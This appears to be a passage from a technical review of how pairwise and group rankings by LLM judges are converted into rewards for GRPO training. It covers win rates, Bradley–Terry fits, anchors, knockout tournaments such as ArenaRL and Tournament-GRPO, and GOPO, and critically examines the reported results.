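p(y) = probability that the judge prefers y to y′, where y′ is another sample from the current policy for the same prompt

By this estimate, story A would beat about four in five new stories by the same model. The estimate is rough in small groups. For an output whose true probability of winning is 0.5, with one vote per opponent, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.29 in a group of 4 and 0.13 in a group of 16.

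Each comparison is worth one point in total, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5, whether the policy writes nonsense or writes well. Researchers therefore can't track progress by plotting the average reward, as they can with verifiable rewards. They have to compare the policy with something outside the group, such as an earlier version of itself. The reward for a given story also falls as the policy improves. A story that beats 80% of the policy's samples early in training may beat only 40% later.

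For the same reason, a win rate of 0.8 in one group doesn't mean the same as 0.8 in another. GRPO doesn't need rewards that are comparable across groups, but *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a pointwise judge on preference pairs to provide them.

The scale of the reward normally doesn't matter either, since GRPO divides it out. It does matter when rewards are combined, as when Yang and colleagues add a reward for correct formatting to a judge's score. A 1-point formatting reward equals the difference between winning no comparisons and winning all of them if the main reward is a win rate, but only a single win if the main reward is a raw count of wins.

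### Fitting Bradley–Terry scores

The Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference of two hidden scores fixes the probability of a win, can also convert results into rewards. Fitting it within a group is much simpler than training a scalar reward model, because it only means finding the four numbers that best explain the sixty votes. These maximise the log-likelihood

log L = sum over pairs of [ w_ij · log σ(s_i − s_j) + w_ji · log σ(s_j − s_i) ]

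At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. With n_ij for the number of votes between i and j, this gives one condition per output:

sum over j of w_ij = sum over j of n_ij · σ(s_i − s_j)

The left side is the number of votes output i won, and the right side is the expected number under the model. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so we can require the scores to sum to zero. This gives about 1.11 for A, 0.23 for B, −0.23 for C and −1.11 for D. With these scores, A has a 71% chance of winning against B, 79% against C and 90% against D. A's expected wins are therefore 7.1 + 7.9 + 9.0 = 24, which matches the table.

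GRPO turns the three sets of rewards into these advantages:

| Conversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wins | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Win rate | +1.38 | +0.31 | −0.31 | −1.38 |
| Bradley–Terry | +1.38 | +0.29 | −0.29 | −1.38 |

The last two rows are almost identical. When every pair has received the same number of votes, the fitted scores always give the same ranking as the win rates, so fitting adds little. Fitting becomes useful when some pairs are missing.

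#### When outputs have met different opponents

Suppose the judge had compared only A with B, B with C, and C with D, with the same votes as before. The win rates would be 0.70 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.30 for D. C would rank above B despite losing to it, because B's other opponent was A, the best story, while C's was D, the worst.

A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this. With these three pairs, it can match every result exactly by setting each difference in score to the logarithm of the odds: ln(7/3) = 0.85 between A and B, ln(6/4) = 0.41 between B and C, and 0.85 between C and D. The scores are then 1.05, 0.20, −0.20 and −1.05, close to those from the full table, with only half the votes. The fit also predicts that A would beat D 89% of the time without using any direct comparison of the two, and in the full table A won that pair 9–1. The prediction depends entirely on the assumption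 that one hidden score per output explains all the results, which happens to hold well for these numbers.

Leaving some pairs of outputs uncompared distorts win rates most when earlier results determine later pairings. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses the Swiss system from chess tournaments for groups of five or more, so outputs with similar records tend to meet. Strong outputs then face strong opponents, which pushes their win rates towards one half. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou and colleagues also choose opponents by current standing, and they fit Bradley–Terry scores because raw win rates would depend on the strength of an output's opponents as well as its own quality.

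#### When one output wins everything

Suppose A had won all 30 of its votes. The fitting condition would require the model's expected number of wins for A to equal 30, but σ is always below 1, so that number can only approach 30. Raising A's score always improves the fit, so the best score is infinite. The same happens whenever one set of outputs has won every vote against the rest. This is common when the judge votes only once per pair, because any ranking without contradictions has an unbeaten output at the top. If two sets of outputs are never compared with each other, the votes don't determine the gap between their scores.

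The usual cure is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large scores from the log-likelihood:

(λ / 2) · sum of s_i²

The fitting condition becomes

observed wins − expected wins = λ · s_i

and it always has a finite solution. If the judge votes once on each pair, ranks the stories A, B, C, D without contradiction, and λ is 1, the scores are 0.80, 0.26, −0.26 and −0.80. The penalty pulls hardest on outputs with few comparisons, which is sensible, since little evidence supports an extreme score for them. But it also means that λ, a number the designer picks, partly decides the gaps between rewards.

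Both methods with incomplete schedules use this penalty. Zhou and colleagues can also count a win as less than a full point, for example 0.9 for a win and 0.1 for a loss. The predicted share of points for an unbeaten output then has to reach only 90%, which is possible with a finite score. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* asks the judge whether its preference is slight, clear or strong, and multiplies that comparison's term in the log-likelihood by 1, 2 or 3, so a strong preference counts as much as three identical votes. This recovers some information about margins without repeated voting, if the judge uses the labels consistently.

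### Converting complete rankings

A judge that reads the whole group can rank the outputs directly. The simplest reward for each output is the number of outputs ranked below it, which again gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four outputs. If the judge produces several rankings, each output's reward is its average across them.

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to such orders. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, an output's chance is its exponentiated score divided by the sum for all outputs still available:

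P(A, B, C, D) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C) + e^(s_D)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C) + e^(s_D)) × e^(s_C) / (e^(s_C) + e^(s_D))

With the scores fitted to the full table, this probability is 0.56 × 0.53 × 0.71, or about 21%. The probability of the reverse order is about 0.3%. For two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The rewards are the scores that make the observed orders most probable, again with a penalty. Without the penalty, an output that always comes first would get an infinite score.

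A ranking of four outputs implies six pairwise results, but the model treats it as three choices. Treating the six results as independent would overstate the evidence, because a judge that misreads one output can misplace it against all three others.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds of one output ranking above another don't depend on which other outputs are on the list. The reversals that Tripathi and colleagues found violate this assumption, and Song and colleagues raise the same concern about listwise scores.

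### Reading the judge's probabilities

Voting ten times on a pair is an expensive way to learn that the judge prefers one output 70% of the time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so if the judge names the winner in one token, a program can read the probability of that token from a single call. *RRC* describes a common version of this reward, which compares each output with one reference output:

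r(y) = probability that the judge names y as the winner over y_ref

The reference is the output the policy produces when it always chooses the most probable next token. If story B were the reference and the judge's probabilities matched its votes in the table, A would get a reward of 0.7, C 0.4 and D 0.2. These rewards preserve the order of the outputs and the size of each win or loss, but only against B, not against stronger or weaker opponents.

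This works much less well when the judge reasons before its verdict. By the time it has written that the first story has the livelier dialogue and the more convincing ending, the verdict is nearly settled, and the token naming the first story gets a probability close to 1. The judge may still be undecided overall, but its indecision now lies in which reasoning it happens to write:

P(y wins) = sum over possible reasonings z of P(z) · P(y wins, given z)

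If a judge model reasons ten times about whether output A is better than output B, it might end with a probability near 1 seven times and near 0 three times. A single call returns one of these extremes, so it carries hardly more information than a single vote. Averaging over several calls recovers the 0.7 preference for A, but takes as many calls as voting.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the effect by rescaling each judge's possible verdicts to run from 0 to 1 and calculating the standard deviation of the verdict under the judge's probabilities. A 70–30 split between verdicts of 0 and 1 would give 0.46. On RewardBench, GPT-4o averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.318 without and 0.215 with. GPT-4o was thus close to certain on most pairs even without reasoning,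 so its token probabilities would show little about the margin with or without it.

Having the judge answer without reasoning restores some of the spread but can lower accuracy. With scores averaged over the judge's probabilities, GPT-4o did slightly better on RewardBench without reasoning (90.5% against 88.6%), but Llama-3.1-8B did worse (68.6% against 74.2%). Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Small judges may therefore be unable to give both graded probabilities and correct verdicts.

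### An early test: win rates for images

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) applied all-pairs win rates to image generation. It trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, with groups of 8 images per prompt. A reward model compared all 28 pairs in each group, and each image's win rate was its reward in GRPO.

The researchers wanted to avoid the compressed scores that pointwise reward models give to similar images. To separate the effect of the conversion from that of the judge, they also trained a version that took the scores of a pointwise reward model, UnifiedReward, and turned them into win rates by checking which image in each pair had the higher score. They tested the models on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image shows the requested details, and on GenEval, an existing benchmark:

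| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Pointwise scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from pointwise scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Using pairwise win rates as rewards scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than using pointwise scores. Converting the same pointwise scores into win rates accounts for 0.70 points of that gain. The other 5.14 came with the switch to a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, as the pairwise judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pairwise comparison from that of the new model.

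The researchers nevertheless consider the conversion the key to stable training. When they trained on raw scores, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, and win rates computed from the same scores largely prevented this. They argue that win rates help by spreading rewards over the whole range from 0 to 1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread alone doesn't change the advantages. Ranks more plausibly help by limiting the effect of outliers. In a group of 8 without ties, the top-ranked image gets an advantage of +1.53 however large its lead, whereas with raw scores, an image that scores slightly above seven tied ones gets +2.65.

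Random errors by the judge did limited damage. When the researchers reversed each verdict with a probability of 10%, the UniGenBench result fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above pointwise training. On average, such errors change a win rate w to 0.1 + 0.8w, which shrinks the gaps between win rates by 20%. GRPO's normalisation reverses this shrinkage, so only random noise remains. It would not remove a consistent bias in the judge.

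Comparing every pair added a modest amount of time for small groups. On a smaller set of processors, computing the rewards this way took 7 seconds per training step with 8 images per prompt, compared with 3 seconds for pointwise scoring. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds compared with 5, because it required 480 calls to the reward model per step instead of 64.

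## Comparing fewer pairs with anchors and tournaments

A judge needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair in a group of N outputs, and twice as many calls if it reads each pair in both orders. This number grows with the square of the group size. Anchors and knockout tournaments keep it proportional to N:

| Schedule | Comparisons | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
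| One anchor | N − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Seeded knockout (ArenaRL) | 2(N − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| Three knockouts (Tournament-GRPO) | 3(N − 1) | 21 | 45 |

Comparing fewer pairs matters most for agents, because each judge call contains two long outputs with all their reasoning and tool calls. Zhang and colleagues train on eight groups of 16 outputs at a time and judge each pair they compare in both orders. Comparing all pairs would take 1,920 judge calls per training step, while their seeded knockout takes 480.

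Fewer comparisons also provide less information, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Eight outputs have 40,320 possible orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Finding the full order therefore takes at least 16 comparisons for 8 outputs and at least 45 for 16 outputs. A single anchor and a seeded knockout both use fewer, so their verdicts alone can't determine the full ranking.

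### Anchors that change with the policy

The schedule with the fewest pairs compares every output with one anchor. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues pick the anchor at random from each group of outputs. An output gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the anchor in every vote, and −1 otherwise. The policy update uses these advantages directly, without GRPO's normalisation.

The anchor and its opponent come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to win, and without ties the advantages average zero across many groups. The researchers argue that this makes normalisation unnecessary. But within a single group, a weak anchor gives almost every output +1. A tie or a split vote counts as −1, which pulls the long-run average below zero.

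On average, this method rewards the same quantity as a win rate over all pairs. If p(y) is the probability that output y beats another sample from the policy, the expected advantage of y is

p(y) · (+1) + (1 − p(y)) · (−1) = 2p(y) − 1

However, one comparison gives a very rough estimate of p(y). For an output with an even chance of winning, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 with one opponent and 0.13 with the 15 opponents in a group of 16. The reward also can't distinguish an output slightly better than the anchor from the best in the group.

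Jia and colleagues discard groups in which the verdicts are too lopsided to be useful. With 16 outputs, their threshold removes a group when 13 or more outputs have the same sign. If the judge's verdicts follow a consistent ranking, a group is kept only when 4 to 12 outputs beat the anchor, so the anchor must rank between 5th and 13th. A random anchor would fall outside that range 7 times out of 16. Each usable group would then require about 27 comparisons instead of 15, still far below the 120 needed to compare every pair, but the policy would also have to write about 28 outputs for every 16 it learns from.

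The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model to judge writing. It reads two texts, writes criteria suited to them, and scores both from 0 to 10. They used it to train Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training, and compared the result with GRPO training on scores from a scalar reward model. They evaluated both methods on 211 writing prompts of their own, using a third reward model that they had trained on human preferences for the same prompts. The model scored 1.23 before training, 2.83 with the scalar baseline, and 3.84 with the new method. On the public benchmark WritingBench, the baseline was ahead, 8.87 to 8.29, even though some of its responses had degenerated into unreadable text.

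Human evaluators compared models that had started from an instruction-trained version. They preferred the new method to the scalar baseline in 28 of 166 cases, preferred the baseline in 18, and saw no difference in the other 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance. The improvement over the starting model was much clearer, at 47 to 13.

The generative judge agreed with human preferences less often than the scalar model it replaced, 57.5% versus 64.7% of the time on one set of writing pairs and 54.8% versus 62.8% on another. So training with a judge that did worse on a fixed test set may have led to a model that writes better. The experiment doesn't isolate the anchor's effect, because the judge, the conversion into advantages and the filter all changed together.

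### Anchors that stay fixed

Jia and colleagues first considered using the best output of an earlier group as the anchor. They rejected the idea because a rapidly improving policy's outputs would soon be compared with a weak anchor.

A fixed anchor becomes less useful even before every output beats it. If the policy's outputs beat the anchor 95% of the time, all 16 outputs win in 44% of groups. At 99%, they all win in 85% of groups. A group with equal rewards provides no training signal for GRPO, so training on that prompt gradually stops.

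Groups with a single loss can harm training. If 15 outputs beat the anchor and one does not, GRPO gives the loser an advantage of −3.87 and each winner +0.26. Once almost every output is better than the anchor, a loss is increasingly likely to be the judge's mistake, and in that case the update strongly penalises a good output. Without normalisation, every output in a group where all of them win would get +1, and the update would reinforce them all regardless of quality, unless a filter removed the group.

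*Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) uses several fixed anchors, which are reference answers of varying quality collected and ranked before training. During training, each output is compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With seven references, an output that beats only the weakest four gets 4/7, or 0.57. The weak references can distinguish between outputs early in training, and the strong ones can do so as the policy improves. But the signal still disappears once every output beats the strongest reference, so the quality of that reference limits how much the policy can improve through these comparisons.

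The authors say that fixed references make the reward stable and less sensitive to occasional mistakes by the judge. Fixing the references does make the reward stable, but it is less sensitive to mistakes because there are several references. With seven, one wrong verdict changes the reward by only 1/7. Since the references are already ranked, a binary search could place an output among them with three comparisons, but a mistake in the first would put the output in the wrong half.

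Fixed references also let researchers track progress. A given output's reward doesn't change as the policy improves, so a rising average means the policy is beating stronger references. With a random anchor, the average stays the same however good the policy becomes.

Scoring a group of N outputs against R references takes N × R comparisons. This is fewer than comparing all pairs only if there are at most seven references for 16 outputs, or three for 8 outputs. If every training prompt needs its own references, someone also has to produce and rank them in advance. The authors report clearly better results than existing methods across four subjective tasks and two models, and human judges agreed in blind comparisons.

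### ArenaRL: a seeded knockout

An anchor shows which outputs are better than it, but not how those outputs compare with each other. In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues use an anchor to produce a preliminary ranking and then hold a knockout tournament. The method trains agents to plan trips and write research reports. For a group of eight travel plans, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes one plan by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, and seven more by random sampling. The greedy plan is the anchor.
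2. The judge compares each sampled plan with the anchor in both orders and scores both plans each time. A sampled plan's preliminary score is the sum of its two scores. The anchor's is its average over the seven comparisons. Sorting these scores gives seeds 1 to 8.
3. In the first round of the knockout, seed 1 meets seed 8, seed 2 meets seed 7, and so on. Winners advance, and the bracket keeps seeds 1 and 2 apart until the final.
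4. The winner ranks first and the other finalist second. The losing semi-finalists take places 3 and 4, and the first-round losers take places 5 to 8. Accumulated scores from all earlier comparisons decide the order of plans that went out in the same round.
5. The ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, which GRPO turns into advantages.

The seeding prevents good plans from eliminating each other early. With a random draw, the second-best of eight plans would have a 3 in 7 chance of being in the same half of the bracket as the best plan, and would then miss the final even if the judge made no mistakes. It would have a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best plan in the first round, and would then end up in the bottom half of the ranking.

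In step 2, the judge doesn't compare the sampled plans with each other, so their seeding order depends on scores from separate calls. This is a weakness because the judge has to apply the same standard in each call, which pairwise comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Seeing the anchor in every call may help the judge stay consistent. Subtracting the anchor's score from the plan's score in the same call would help more, because it would cancel any leniency towards both, but the algorithm uses each plan's own score.

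The knockout also concentrates its comparisons on the best plans. Half of the plans play only one match, and the order of places 5 to 8 depends on accumulated scores. This is a problem because GRPO trains on every place in the ranking, not just the winner.

A wrong verdict also does more harm in a knockout. If the judge wrongly rules against the best plan in its first match, the plan can finish no higher than fifth, and its advantage drops from +1.53 to −0.22 or lower. If the judge made the same mistake while comparing all pairs once, the best plan would still have six wins out of seven and an advantage of +1.29. Judging each pair in both orders makes such mistakes less likely.

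### Does the format matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested five formats by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with groups of eight. They had already fine-tuned the model on examples of travel planning. Their benchmark, Open-Travel, has 250 requests, 50 for each of five kinds of task. For each request, two language models compared the trained model's output with one from a strong commercial model. The table shows the share of these comparisons that the trained model won, ignoring ties:

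| Format | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

Double elimination removes an output after two defeats instead of one. The Swiss system removes none, and here all outputs play three rounds. The researchers list it as needing N log N comparisons, but three rounds of four matches make 12, fewer than in the seeded knockout.

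Policies trained with the seeded knockout scored within half a point of those trained by comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. The researchers conclude that the knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately, but they tested only how well the policies performed, not how closely the two rankings agreed.

The differences between formats come almost entirely from one kind of task, searching for places near a given location. On these requests, the anchor-only model won 41.3% of comparisons, compared with 66.3% for the all-pairs model and 69.9% for the seeded-knockout model. Averaged over the other four kinds of task, the anchor-only, Swiss and all-pairs models won between 24.4% and 24.6%, and the seeded-knockout model won 23.2%. On most of the benchmark, then, seven comparisons with an anchor worked as well as comparing all 28 pairs.

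The test doesn't isolate the value of seeding either. The double-elimination tournament differed from the seeded knockout in both the draw, which was random, and the number of losses allowed. The test didn't include a single-elimination knockout with a random draw.

Group size had a larger effect than format. With the seeded knockout, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of 2, 32.5% for groups of 8, and 41.8% for groups of 16. A seeded knockout of 16 takes 30 comparisons, two more than comparing all pairs in a group of 8, yet its win rate was 9 points higher. Reducing the number of comparisons may therefore be most useful when it allows a larger group, although the policy then has to generate twice as many outputs.

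### How ArenaRL compares with pointwise training

ArenaRL's main result on Open-Travel, the 41.8% win rate, came from training with groups of 16. GRPO with pointwise scores from the same judge, Qwen3-Max, reached 16.4%, the same as before training. Compressed scores could explain why pointwise training brought no improvement, but only ArenaRL's judge was given the reasoning and tool calls. The evaluators also assessed the reasoning, so ArenaRL's training covered part of what the test measured that the baseline's training left out.

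Qwen3-Max was also one of the two evaluators, alongside Claude-4-Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues report only the average of the two, so readers can't check whether the gap was smaller with Claude-4-Sonnet, which played no part in training. The models' evaluations agreed with human ones in 73.9% of cases. This suggests that the gains don't just reflect one judge's preferences, although some of the gains might.

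On the second benchmark, Open-DeepResearch, ArenaRL's win rate was 64.3% and GRPO's was 25.2%. These figures count only valid outputs, because agents sometimes ran out of context before finishing their reports. ArenaRL produced a valid report for 99% of the 100 requests. GRPO did so for 17%, down from 32% before reinforcement learning, so its win rate is based on only 17 reports. If unfinished reports counted as losses, the win rates would be roughly 64% and 4%.

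The comparison on valid outputs therefore understates ArenaRL's lead, but much of that lead comes from finishing more reports. A program can check whether a report is finished, so a fixed penalty for unfinished reports might have given the baseline much of the same benefit without comparing reports with each other.

Writing tasks, which involve no tool calls, may provide a fairer test. Averaged over three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL scored 80.30 and GRPO 73.60, compared with 72.17 before reinforcement learning. ArenaRL's lead of 6.7 points is smaller than on the agent tasks but still substantial.

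Ranking can also work when the policy starts out very weak. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Open-Travel without first fine-tuning it on examples, and its score on place searches rose from 0% to 71% in 160 steps. They don't report this run's results on other kinds of tasks.

### Tournament-GRPO: repeating the knockout

Yang and colleagues repeat a knockout tournament with new random draws instead of seeding it. In a group of eight research reports, the first draw makes four pairs, and the judge picks a winner from each. The winners meet in a second round, and two of them reach the final. Every win earns one point, so the champion gets 3, the other finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1, and the first-round losers 0. The program then shuffles the reports, runs another tournament, and adds up the points.

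The total s of each report becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (s − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

A report in the required format gets 1 extra point before GRPO computes the advantages. If all reports follow the format, the rescaling makes no difference, because GRPO normalises the rewards again.

Repetition corrects for unlucky draws, but it does not lead to the same rewards as comparing all pairs. Suppose that the judge's verdicts always follow one true ranking. Over many random draws, eight reports would average these points and advantages:

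| True rank | Points per knockout | Advantage from knockouts | Advantage from all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | +2.32 | +1.53 |
| 2 | 1.43 | +0.61 | +1.09 |
| 3 | 1.00 | +0.14 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.69 | −0.21 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 0.46 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0.29 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −0.80 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −1.53 |

Repeated knockouts reinforce the best report much more strongly than comparing all pairs does, and they distinguish less between the weaker reports. If repeated knockouts train a better policy, this emphasis on the best report could be the reason.

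The points also don't depend on the strength of the opponents. A report that loses to the eventual champion in the first round gets the same zero as one that loses to a poor report. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the same matches would account for opponent strength. Zhou and colleagues fit such scores to the incomplete schedule in *Reasoning Arena*.

#### The effect of repetition

In Yang and colleagues' other version, the judge picks two winners out of four, and the tournament stops once two reports remain. A group of eight then takes three calls instead of seven, but each call contains twice as many reports. The table shows the scores on their benchmark of research tasks after one and two passes through the training data:

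| Tournaments per group | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Comparing all pairs scored 46.25 after the first pass and 50.57 after the second.

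Scores did not rise steadily with the number of tournaments, as they should have if repetition simply reduced noise in the reward. With pairs, three tournaments gave the best result after the first pass and the worst after the second. With fours, three did much worse than either two or four after both passes. The researchers suggest that different formats suit different stages of training. But each figure comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern. Each run took between about 1,700 and 3,600 hours of processor time on expensive hardware, so repeating them is costly.

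The results were more orderly after a third pass, when the three reported versions with pairs scored 51.91 with one tournament, 54.46 with four, and 55.34 with eight. Repeating the tournament may therefore help when training is longer, though these are also single runs.

#### How large is the lead?

Yang and colleagues' best second-pass score, 55.09, is 4.38 points above their strongest baseline. That baseline is GDPO, the pointwise method that normalises each criterion separately, which scored 50.71. They claim a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but that is their lead over all pairs, which scored 50.57.

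Choosing the best setting matters more than this small discrepancy. The researchers tried ten versions of their method and only one of each baseline, so their best score was more likely to be high by chance. The ten versions averaged 51.8 after the second pass, about one point above GDPO and all pairs, and four of them scored below both.

Because the training judge also graded these results, the researchers had a different model regrade the first-pass models, including the tournament versions trained with fours. The versions with one to four tournaments scored between 38.64 and 43.06, compared with 35.50 for all pairs and 33.53 for GDPO. Every tournament version therefore beat all pairs, whereas the three-tournament version had scored below all pairs with the original judge. The two- and four-tournament versions were the top two with both judges, but the four-tournament version was second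 with the original judge and first with the new one. The new judge's scores varied by only about a tenth of a point when it graded the same models three times. It did not regrade the second-pass models, including the one that scored 55.09.

On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, tournaments had no clear advantage over all pairs. Comparing all pairs scored 51.69, higher than three of the four tournament versions, and only the version with two tournaments did better, at 52.54. All four tournament versions had trained with pairs in this test. The evidence for comparison over pointwise scoring was clearer, since all the pointwise methods scored lower, between 48.21 and 50.55.

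#### Calls and hours

Using one tournament instead of all pairs cut the calls by three quarters but shortened the first pass by only a third, from 88.6 hours to 59.7. Two tournaments took 62.9 hours and three took 67.8. Four took 73.1 hours, less than all pairs, even though four tournaments make as many calls (28).

Pointwise training took only 11.5 hours on average. The researchers list eight calls per group for it, one for each report, but three of the five pointwise methods in that average score every criterion separately. With five to seven criteria, those methods need 40 to 56 calls for eight reports, more than comparing all pairs takes. The number of calls can't explain why pointwise training was so much faster. The length of the reports and the judge's prompts may have mattered, but the researchers don't break down the hours.

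## From ranks to model updates

A knockout tournament produces an order, but GRPO needs numbers. In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues number the outputs from rank 0 for the best to rank N − 1 for the worst and space the rewards evenly:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Without ties, both numbers depend only on N. The ranks are always the whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, which average (N − 1)/2, so the mean reward is 1/2. Those whole numbers have a variance of (N² − 1)/12, and dividing them by N − 1 divides the variance by (N − 1)²:

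variance of r = (N² − 1) / (12(N − 1)²) = (N + 1) / (12(N − 1))

The best output lies 1/2 above the mean, so its advantage is

A_best = (1/2) / √variance = √( 3(N − 1) / (N + 1) )

A_best is 1.34 for a group of 4, 1.53 for a group of 8 and 1.63 for a group of 16, and it never exceeds √3, or about 1.73. The other advantages fall in equal steps to −A_best. For the four stories A to D, ranks and majority-win counts both give advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, while vote shares gave ±1.38 and ±0.31.

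Any other evenly spaced scale gives the same advantages. *RankBuffer* (2026), for example, uses rewards from −1 to 1. It also adds a separate reward for following the required format, so its advantages also depend on which outputs follow that format.

### What even spacing changes

With ranks, one extreme score can't dominate a group. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with five outputs that a scalar reward model has scored. The table adds the advantages that GRPO would compute from the ranks, using the N − 1 version of the standard deviation throughout:

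| Raw score | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on raw scores | +1.71 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.92 |
| GRPO on ranks | +1.26 | +0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| GOPO | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The score of 3.0 raises the mean to 0.4, so training on raw scores makes even the second-best output less probable, while training on ranks makes it more probable. Using ranks is better if the 3.0 is an error by the reward model. But if the first output really is far better than the rest, ranks weaken the most useful signal in the group.

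Choi and colleagues trust only the order of a reward model's scores. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) add that the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so training pushes scores apart indefinitely unless something restrains it. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues want to keep meaningful gaps because they determine the relative size of the updates. The two positions are compatible if the gaps in a reward model's scores are unreliable but repeated comparisons can supply better ones.

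Discarding the gaps matters most when quality is uneven. Suppose one output in a group of eight is excellent and the other seven are equally mediocre. Accurate scores would give the excellent output an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A strict ranking gives the excellent output only +1.53 and spreads the other seven from +1.09 to −1.53, even though they are equally good. If three of the mediocre outputs follow the same template and happen to rank second to fourth, their advantages add up to 1.96, so the template gets more total reinforcement than the excellent output. Lin and colleagues describe this problem for frequent but non-winning strategies in general.

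Even spacing also makes small mistakes matter more. Swapping two neighbours in a group of eight changes each one's advantage by 0.44, however close they are in quality. With raw scores, swapping two outputs with almost equal scores would hardly matter. If the judge swaps the fourth and fifth outputs, the better one becomes less probable and the worse one more probable. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, warns that such inversions misdirect the update.

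### GOPO: the same scores without their sizes

Choi and colleagues' method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), takes the scores of an ordinary scalar reward model and keeps only their order. It doesn't standardise the ranks but assigns the advantages directly:

A = 2 − 4 · rank / (N − 1)

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and to hold conversations, sampling 8 outputs for each of 128 prompts per step. GPT-5 then compared the outputs of GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided. Averaged over all the reported training stages and three sampling temperatures, GOPO won this share of comparisons:

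| Model size | Summaries (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55 | 51 |
| 4 billion | 53 | 53 |
| 8 billion | 57 | 53 |

GOPO's advantage is consistent but small, and it didn't always last. Its win rate was only 50% over the last three reported stages of the 4-billion-parameter summarisation runs.

GOPO's clearer benefit was faster training. In four of the runs, it reached GRPO's final validation reward after 50% to 70% of the training steps. In comparisons judged by GPT-5, the GOPO models from those earlier steps beat the final GRPO models 52% or 53% of the time.

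Some of this speed may come from larger updates rather than better ones. GRPO's squared advantages always average 1, while GOPO's average

4(N + 1) / (3(N − 1))

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. GOPO's advantages are therefore the same as those of GRPO on ranks, multiplied by 1.31. Choi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this enlarges the random part of the gradient, and they connect it to GOPO's faster departure from the reference policy. An optimiser such as Adam cancels a constant factor in the whole gradient, but larger advantages still count for more against the KL penalty. Comparing GOPO with GRPO on ranks, or with GRPO under a weaker KL penalty, would show how much of the gain comes from discarding the score gaps.

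### Groups with nothing to rank

With verifiable rewards, GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. Niu and colleagues found that the share of such groups fell below 40% late in training on reasoning problems. A strict ranking always has a first and a last place, so every group produces an update.

The drawback is that equally good outputs produce as large an update as clearly different ones. If the judge orders equally good outputs at random, the noise tends to cancel over many groups. But if it prefers the longer ones, every such group pushes the policy towards longer outputs as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

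Ranking also sets no minimum standard. Four of eight travel plans get positive advantages even if all eight are unusable, and the least bad plan gets +1.53. This can help early in training, because a policy that can't yet write a usable plan may still learn from plans that come closer. But the top-ranked plan gets the same reward whether or not it is usable. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* lists this lack of an absolute quality scale as a weakness of both pairwise and group ranking.

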